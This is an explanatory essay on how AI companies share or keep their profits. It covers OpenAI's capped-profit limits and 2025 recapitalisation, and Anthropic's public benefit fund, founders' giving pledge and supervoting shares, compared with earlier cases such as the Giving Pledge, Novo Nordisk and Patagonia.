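No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by early December 2026. That includes OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, although it had already capped its first investors' returns in 2019.

Another early agreement about AGI appears to have ended before it could take effect. Under a term in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording back to 2019 and reports that the term appeared to end on April 27, 2026. This was a bargain between two companies, not a gift to the public, but it fits the same pattern, because Microsoft gave up little by agreeing to the term when AGI seemed remote.

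Anthropic made the most specific recent promise, a month before it sold shares to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and one possible focus is workers who lose out to AI.

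Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $87 billion after the first day of trading. Unlike the Windfall Clause, a stake in the company is a claim on profits of any size. A 5% stake would be worth more to the public than the clause in any year when Anthropic earned less than about $1.6 trillion. The board could also add to the stake as the company's value rises, by an amount that depends on what the baseline rule means. After a tenfold rise, it could add 10% of the shares if each step is 50% above the last one, or 36% if each step is 50% of the original baseline.

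But the board does not have to add anything, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so Anthropic's shareholders lose nothing until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called the plan "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). The Windfall Clause, by contrast, would create an outside distributor with a legal right to be paid.

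Announcing the fund before the share sale had one clear advantage. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it helped investors "know what they're buying." People who bought shares in November could factor the fund into the price they paid. If Anthropic had announced it afterwards, it would have been giving away part of what they had just bought.

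Other proposals leave the sharing to governments. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to the public. The proposal did not commit any of OpenAI's own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of companies such as OpenAI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately told Sanders he supported public ownership but not at that level. President Trump has also spoken of a "partnership with the American public," without saying how large a share the public would get.

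A public petition, The AI Pledge for Humanity, also asks people who benefit from AI to share their gains and support a permanent, unconditional income for everyone. More than 1,000 people have signed it. Anyone can sign, including people who have no AI profits to share.

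## OpenAI's limits on profit, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI promised to share its profits years before it had any, and on much stricter terms than the Windfall Clause would set. From 2019, its investors and staff could earn only a limited return, and everything above the limit belonged to a charity. In October 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, the charity gave up that claim in return for 26% of the company. The exchange made the charity very rich immediately, but if OpenAI ever earns a windfall, the public will probably get much less of it than it would have under the 2019 terms.

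### A charity with no shares to offer

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit can sell things and pay salaries, but it has no shareholders and may not hand its profits to the people who run it. The founding announcement said OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would share any patents with the world. The founders registered it in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help. For OpenAI those people are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

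By making OpenAI a nonprofit, the founders gave up the shares they would have kept in an ordinary start-up, which several of them had the money or reputation to start instead. A 5% stake in a company worth $500 billion is worth $25 billion, but OpenAI had no product in 2015, so the founders could not have known how much they were giving up. They also had a practical reason for openness, since Sutskever wrote in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI later published, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

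Recruitment was expensive because Google could offer researchers valuable shares and OpenAI, as a charity, had none. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Donors had pledged $1 billion at the start, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million.

### The 100-fold cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computers and wanted to offer staff the kind of equity they could get at a start-up. Investors and employees could each receive up to a maximum agreed in advance, and any return beyond that would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the maximum was 100 times what they put in.

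TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get $4 billion, and if it came to $50 billion, the nonprofit would get $49 billion. The nonprofit would therefore benefit from this investment only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well.

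OpenAI's leaders thought extraordinary profits were possible. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* (Lovely, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world."

The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. Everyone who invested or took equity signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

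The first investors renounced little when they accepted the cap, since very few investments return 100 times the money. In exchange, they got a share in a leading laboratory that had never sold one before. The cap makes more sense from the nonprofit's side. The nonprofit had owned everything OpenAI might ever earn, and in 2019 it began selling the first part of those earnings while keeping the rest.

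The size of OpenAI's profit caps soon became hard to tell. OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI did not publish them. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would become 619-fold after ten years. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* says that OpenAI never acknowledged this change, and suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that tended to negotiate profit caps with its investors. This seems fair, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update its structure "as the world changes."

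### How investors and staff came to matter

A founder who refuses shares cannot refuse them for anyone else. Each time OpenAI raised money or granted equity, more people had contractual interests to protect and a reason to want its profit limits loosened.

OpenAI had to keep raising money to pay for computing, eventually more than any charity could have raised from donors. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, emailed his former colleagues that December: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. By late 2025, Lovely writes, OpenAI was projected to burn through $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029.

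Staff equity changed the balance of power inside OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss him, but in practice it could not do so against the wishes of the people whose work made the company valuable.

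SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on a restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Lovely had earlier counted $26.6 billion that OpenAI might have to pay back if the restructuring failed. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent California's attorney general a letter defending its plans. That month, Lovely reports, the company wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of how the nonprofit governed it.

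Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that OpenAI's limit of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds." He is almost certainly right about a cap this high. SoftBank's round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so an investor who bought at that price would reach a 100-fold return only if the company came to be worth $30 trillion.

A lower cap could have put investors off, though. Suppose an investor has a 5% chance of getting back 40 times their money and a 95% chance of getting back only what they put in. Without a cap, each dollar returns $2.95 on average. A tenfold cap cuts that to $1.45, even though it applies in only one case out of twenty. OpenAI never disclosed the later caps, so outsiders cannot tell how many investors faced a similar reduction.

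The first investors may also have been close to their profit caps. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when they invested, and later share issues had not diluted their stakes, they would have reached their caps at a valuation of $300 billion and gained nothing from further growth.

Altman gave a different explanation in May 2025, writing that capped profits had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is weak, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the caps would rarely apply and removing them would be worth little. Lovely infers that investors fought the caps because they now saw a real chance of reaching them. That fits the contracts better, although a simpler structure also makes it easier to list a company on a stock exchange.

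OpenAI could not dictate terms as the University of Toronto's Insulin Committee had, because it needed its investors' money.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and academics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, began reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the revised restructuring on October 28.

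The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Everyone who held capped interests exchanged them for ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings when the restructuring was completed.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
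| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not said how many. The Information, citing someone involved in the talks, reported that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

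Microsoft could have blocked the deal, so the terms had to satisfy it too. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. It also exchanged a large claim on capped profits for a smaller claim on unlimited profits. Its $13 billion investment had grown about tenfold on paper.

### What the attorneys general required

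Delaware and California let the deal proceed on conditions that mostly concern control and safety. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board.

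The California Attorney General (2025) set out further terms in a signed memorandum. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which it can give up. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up the shares or to change the company's mission. The state did not reserve a right to refuse, but it could go to court during that time. OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge, and publish a yearly report on progress towards the mission.

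Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so those directors would be supervising themselves. Lovely quotes Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, as saying that this overlap undermines the power to dismiss directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, was more hopeful, noting that Foundation directors owe a legal duty to the mission and that the attorneys general can enforce it.

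The two states required a second director to leave the company's board within a year. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, was joining its board.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It tried to in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but the dismissal was reversed within days, which supports Weissman's conclusion. The Foundation's new shares also give it a conflict of interest. If halting a model's release reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion.

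None of the conditions restored a limit on profits. California relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum gives a value for the claim the nonprofit gave up. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts told CalMatters the deal could revive worries about the misuse of charitable tax exemptions.

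### Did the public gain or lose?

OpenAI argues that a large stake now is worth more to its nonprofit than a distant claim on profits that might never arrive. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Under the caps, the nonprofit would mostly have had to wait until investors had collected their maximum returns. If OpenAI could not raise enough money, it might never have earned profits above the caps.

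The critics consider what happens if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it once described. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, called the restructuring the "greatest theft in human history". He argues that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, before counting profits above the caps. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that from the public's point of view, OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history.

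A bid from Musk gives some support to the complaint about the price. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, and the board refused. The offer was about a third of the $300 billion valuation at which SoftBank agreed to invest the following month. But Musk owned a competing company and might have offered extra to control or obstruct a rival.

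Comparing the two structures requires assuming how much investors and staff could have collected in total under the caps. Reports in 2023 implied around $250 billion for Microsoft and the other investors at the time. OpenAI then raised tens of billions more, so this comparison assumes a total of $1 trillion. For simplicity, it also assumes that the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors and staff had collected that full amount, and that the Foundation's 26% stake stays undiluted.

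| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion, plus the warrant |

At the modest value in the first row, the public gets 26% under the new structure and would have received nothing under the old one. At the extreme value in the last row, it would have received 97% under the caps. Even if the warrant raised the Foundation's share to 40%, the resulting $12.4 trillion would be less than half of what the public would have received under the caps. The two structures give the public the same amount when OpenAI is worth the limit divided by 0.74. If the limit was actually $3 trillion, that value rises to about $4 trillion.

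The $30.9 trillion comes from Lovely, who derived it from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. A company priced at 25 times its annual profit would need to earn about $1.2 trillion a year to be worth that much, which is close to the windfall threshold. The caps would have given the public most of the money in the outcome the Windfall Clause was meant for.

The caps can be better for the public even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $30.9 trillion. Ignoring the warrant, the public would do better on average under the caps if the chance of the higher value is more than about 0.6%. This treats every dollar as equally useful, though, and a foundation could perhaps do more good with $130 billion before AGI than with another trillion afterwards.

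OpenAI can reply that the caps would have made success less likely. In the extreme case, the public would have received 3.7 times as much with the caps, so removing them would have to make that case 3.7 times as likely to compensate. That is hard to believe unless OpenAI was close to running out of money. The investors' conditions show that some money was at risk, but OpenAI had already raised tens of billions of dollars with the caps in place.

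A better reply to the critics is that the caps were already rising. If the reported 20% annual increase applied to everyone, the $1 trillion limit would have reached $15.4 trillion after fifteen years. The nonprofit would then have received $15.5 trillion of the $30.9 trillion, nearly double the value of a 26% stake. After a little over seventeen years, it would have received less than the stake is worth. The critics' comparison is therefore right for the caps OpenAI announced in 2019, but it overstates what the nonprofit would have received under the caps as they probably stood by 2025.

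The Foundation's stake is also a larger commitment than the Windfall Clause would have been. At the windfall threshold, the clause would take 0.9% of profit, while the Foundation has a claim to 26%. The clause would take more only if OpenAI earned over $17 trillion a year. But the clause would pay an independent distributor in cash, whereas the Foundation gets money only when OpenAI pays dividends or the Foundation sells shares.

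### Altman's shares

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. He had a small indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. He has said he took no equity because the nonprofit needed a majority of directors without a stake. Having no equity also allowed him to vote on matters where directors with a financial interest could not.

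In September 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's board was considering giving Sam Altman 7% of the company, a stake that would have been worth $35 billion at the October 2025 valuation. News reports said that he received no shares in the recapitalisation. OpenAI's own breakdown does not show whether he did, because it lists employees and investors as a single group.

If Altman never takes a stake, he will have given up more than 100 times as much as Volvo did with its seat belt, and with a much better idea of the amount. He would easily meet the tests of availability and knowledge, but it is less clear that he would meet the test of net cost. He was already rich from other investments, and some of those companies do business with OpenAI. Reddit, for instance, agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data while he was a large shareholder. The board could also still grant him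 shares, so for now he has only postponed the gain. His restraint did not preserve the caps, since OpenAI removed them for everyone who did hold equity.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had donated roughly $38 million to the nonprofit. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI replied that in 2017 he had supported creating a for-profit company, and that he left when he could not control it. It published emails as evidence and pointed out that he now ran a competitor, xAI.

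In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict removed the last serious legal threat to the restructuring. Lovely notes that the judge had earlier said she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, meaning a legal right to bring the claim. But the price the nonprofit accepted did not mainly concern one donor, and the attorneys general, who clearly had standing, chose not to bring a claim.

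### What the Foundation has spent

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The shares were worth $140.2 billion and the rights, presumably the warrant, $26.8 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of the value of these holdings.

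Nearly all of the 2025 money came from the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million programme for community groups in the United States. The fund's first round gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations, which could spend it as they wished. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, a further $9.5 million completed the programme, and the foundation has committed another $50 million for 2026.

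The Foundation's spending rose in 2026. In March it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The money would go to medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes testing models and preparing for biological threats. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

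Spending $1 billion a year is very little for a foundation that owns $167 billion, though it is a lot for one that hired most of its senior staff in the spring. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which here would be $8.4 billion. The rule does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. The Foundation also has good reasons to go slowly, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and it gives up any later growth in those it sells. But the argument for swapping the caps for shares was that the money would be available before AGI arrives. OpenAI announced no deadline for the Foundation's first large commitment, $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, which would take until about 2050 to spend at $1 billion a year.

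## Giving up money and giving up control: the Anthropic founders' pledge

OpenAI began as a charity, with no shares for its founders. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start a rival, took ordinary shares and promised to give away 80% of them. Those shares were worth about $154 billion in early December 2026, about 550 times what Volvo gave up by sharing its seat belt. But the promise is not legally binding, and a special share lets the founders keep half the votes even after they have given the money away.

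### The right, the money and the control

A creator can give up the exclusive right to an invention, the money it earns, or control over what people do with it. The Curies gave up all three, since anyone could use their published method without paying or asking. The University of Toronto kept its insulin patent and used it to control quality and price, but took far less money than a monopolist would have.

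Companies can separate money from control by issuing some shares that carry only a claim on profits and others that carry only votes. Founders can then give away nearly all their wealth and keep control of the company. They will seldom give up the exclusive right to the technology, because an AI company's secret weights belong to the company and its investors have paid for them.

| | Exclusive right | Money | Control |
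| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Curies, radium | Gave up | Gave up | Gave up |
| University of Toronto, insulin | Kept until the patents expired | Took 5% of sales | Kept until the patents expired |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Stays with the company | No known shares so far | Kept, as chief executive |
| Anthropic's founders, if they keep their pledge | Stays with the company | Give up 80% of their shares | Keep |

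The founders' money could support people who lose their jobs to AI. But whoever controls the company decides which models it releases, who may use them and at what price, and these decisions may affect the public more than the founders' fortunes do.

### What the seven founders promised

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." Anthropic repeated the pledge in October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The founders who made it are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

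The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Any of the seven could cancel without breaking a contract. They have set no dates and chosen no recipients, and they could give the shares to their own private foundations and still decide how to spend the money. They have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the flotation, so large gifts may not begin until late 2027.

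The value of the pledge has nearly doubled since the spring. Anthropic's last private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. The public paid $83 in November, and the price then swung widely. On December 4 it reached a record $124.17 before dropping to $114.44 the same morning, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻.

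| Share price | When | Value of the pledged 80% | What each founder would keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $58.90 | Private round, spring 2026 | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 | Flotation, November 18 | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $87.64 | November 23 | $118 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $114.44 | Morning of December 4 | $154 billion | $5.5 billion |

These figures are based on the founders' holdings at the end of September and don't account for any shares they sold in the flotation. They include some stock options, which cost money to exercise, but the options are only about 1% of the total.

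Amodei has already put 4.6 million of his shares in donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives the shares permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which causes should get the money. At $114.44 each, the shares are worth about $526 million, or a little over 2% of what he has promised. He no longer owns them, but he still votes them under an agreement with the funds.

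Anthropic's staff have a stronger incentive to give. About half take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for every share pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for every share pledged by a newer employee. A long-serving employee who gives up $1 million of stock therefore sends $4 million to charity, and Anthropic's other shareholders bear the remaining $3 million. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion.

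The company's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the shares, is separate from the founders' pledge. Anthropic had left the baseline price for adding more shares to the fund vague, but Canelakes reports that it is the $83 flotation price. The board may therefore add another 2% of the company once the share price reaches about $124.50. The price came within 33 cents of that on December 4.

### One share with half the votes

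Anthropic has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold mostly Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. The structure depends on two other classes, F and T. Each is a single share that has votes but no claim on profits.

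A company jointly owned by the seven founders holds the Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The filing tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

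The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who may not directly own Anthropic stock. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the Class F share determines who fills the rest. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth trustee seat was empty.

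The founders' votes do not shrink as they give away shares. Each founder stays in the group that controls the Class F share by keeping 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the flotation, about 4.8 million shares worth $550 million in early December. The Class F share disappears only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, so three founders could keep 50.1% of the votes while owning 0.08% of the company. The 80% pledge would leave each founder with ten times the required minimum.

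### Why the founders want the votes

Anthropic planned supervoting shares mainly to insulate its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to two people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The seven founders had never had extra votes. They each own about 1.4% of the company, so without extra votes they would have little say after the IPO, as The Next Web points out in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

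OpenAI's history makes this a serious argument, because its investors made their funding conditional on removing the limits on their profits. If Anthropic's founders gave away ordinary voting shares, the charities would sell most of them to raise cash, and the buyers would mostly be investment funds with a duty to seek high returns. The more shares the founders gave away, the faster investors who might object to delaying a profitable model would gain influence over Anthropic. The Class F share lets the founders be generous without this side effect.

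Meta and Snap also gave their founders extra votes, and those founders had made no comparable promise about safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) grants that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that it concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments about safety and acceptable uses could shape Anthropic's AI for years. Public shareholders can't replace that group if its judgment is bad.

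The trust is supposed to check the founders' power, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that it will do much to limit them. He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, since none of them made a career in AI safety research. However, people who have run large institutions may be better at standing up to a chief executive.

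Anthropic's employees would have a financial reason to side with the founders. According to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. Together, these were worth more than $320 billion in early December. OpenAI's staff had much less at stake in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board took Altman back. The trust's directors might meet the same resistance if they stopped a product that employees wanted to sell.

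Even so, the trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees own no shares that would lose value if they made a cautious decision, and the trust can choose directors who owe nothing to the founders. Nobody will know how well this independence works until the trust and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

### Would the pledge be a renunciation?

The pledge does well on three of the four tests. The gain is available, although the founders couldn't collect all of it quickly, because the 1.35 billion pledged shares exceed the 1.127 billion that Anthropic (2026) reported selling in its flotation, and a sudden sale of that size would push the price down. The founders own the shares personally. They also know the value of what they are giving up far more exactly than Volvo or the Curies could have, because the shares trade on the stock market every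 working day.

The difficulty is net cost, because the founders have so far given up almost nothing apart from Amodei's 4.6 million shares, and they can withdraw. If they keep the pledge, each will lose about $22 billion. Tax deductions, admiration, easier recruitment, and perhaps gentler treatment from politicians who worry about AI fortunes would offset some of that loss, but together these are very unlikely to be worth $22 billion to anyone. A completed pledge would therefore be a real renunciation of money, and by far the largest in this history.

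Fulfilling the pledge would not require the founders to give up power, which may turn out to be more valuable than the money. Suppose their control is worth a tenth of the company, because it lets them decide what some of the most capable AI in the world may do. Anthropic was worth about $2.07 trillion at the December 4 price, counting options and other shares it may have to issue. The founders would then keep control worth about $207 billion while giving away $154 billion. They couldn't sell that control, so the comparison is loose. But people who expect AI to transform the world should expect control of a leading developer to matter more than money.

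The pledge also covers only the founders' wealth. The seven own about 9% of Anthropic after the flotation, so 80% of their holding is 7.5% of the company. The other 92.5% belongs to investors, employees and the Public Benefit Fund. With the fund included, about 12% of the company is promised to the public, not counting employees' gifts. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI when that company restructured.

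The founders' 7.5%, like the fund, could raise more for the public than the Windfall Clause would, unless Anthropic's annual profit passed about $2 trillion. But selling the shares early would fix the amount, and the charities would get nothing from any later windfall.

### How billionaires have kept similar promises

The best evidence on voluntary promises of this size comes from the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010.

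The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, examined the record in 2025. Of the 57 Americans and couples who had signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. By the institute's count, only one living couple in the group, John and Laura Arnold, had given enough to fulfil the pledge. Of 22 American signatories who had died, 8 had given away at least half.

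The people who run the Giving Pledge called the report misleading and said it relied on incomplete data. The figure for living signatories does prove little, because the pledge lets them wait until they die to give. The figure for signatories who have died is more damaging, because even if the institute missed a few large bequests, a good many of them appear to have broken a public promise.

Part of the problem is that a fortune shrinks only if its owner gives away more than it earns, and setting up an organisation to spend billions well takes time. A donor who earns 10% a year on a fortune and gives away 5% of it each year will be almost twice as rich after fifteen years. Buffett has given away more than half the Berkshire Hathaway shares he owned in 2006, yet he is roughly three times as rich as he was then. MacKenzie Scott received about $36 billion of Amazon stock in her divorce, gave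 away some $26 billion between 2019 and 2025, and still had tens of billions left.

The Anthropic founders' promise avoids this problem because it covers a percentage of their shares. If they gave away 5% of their original holding each year, they would finish in sixteen years regardless of the share price. Anyone could also check their progress by counting shares, at least while they have to disclose their holdings. The Giving Pledge is much harder to check, since half of a billionaire's lifetime wealth has no agreed value.

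But a rising price makes each remaining share harder to give away. When the founders started the company in 2021, 80% of their equity was worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. That 80% gained about $36 billion between November 23 and December 4, 2026.

### Owners who transferred the company

Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, kept the Giving Pledge most completely, largely before it existed. In 1984 he secretly transferred nearly everything he owned, including his stake in the company, to a foundation and kept a few million dollars. The foundation gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, while he was still alive. When the company became far more valuable after the transfer, he had no decision left to make because he no longer owned the shares.

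Some founders have gone further and made a charity the permanent owner of a company, as the Rust brothers hoped to do with their cotton picker. The largest example is the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It started after the physiologist August Krogh got permission from the University of Toronto in 1922 to make insulin in Denmark. He and his partners put the business under a foundation a few years later. The Pedersen brothers, who ran a competing firm called Novo, created their own foundation in 1951. The two companies and their foundations merged in 1989.

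The Novo Nordisk Foundation now holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes, and its rules forbid it to sell the shares that give it control. In October 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation used its voting power to push for a much larger change of directors than the board wanted. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman became chairman of the company's board. Other shareholders did not have the votes to stop this. OpenAI's nonprofit had the same kind of legal power in 2023 but could not use it successfully against staff opposition.

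Foundation ownership appears to make companies last longer. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Some of the difference probably reflects which companies founders choose to hand over, since they rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business.

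Foundation ownership does not make companies generous to customers. Novo Nordisk raised its American insulin prices roughly in step with Lilly's, although its controlling owner was a charity that gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year to research and humanitarian work. A foundation that depends on a company's profits has a reason to want those profits to be high. If Anthropic's founders put their shares into foundations, the foundations would have the same reason to want Anthropic to charge as much as it could.

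Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, is closer to Anthropic because its founder separated money from control. In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, his wife and their two children gave away the whole company, worth about $3 billion. A trust received the 2% of shares that carried all the votes. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's spare profits, then around $100 million a year, on protecting the environment.

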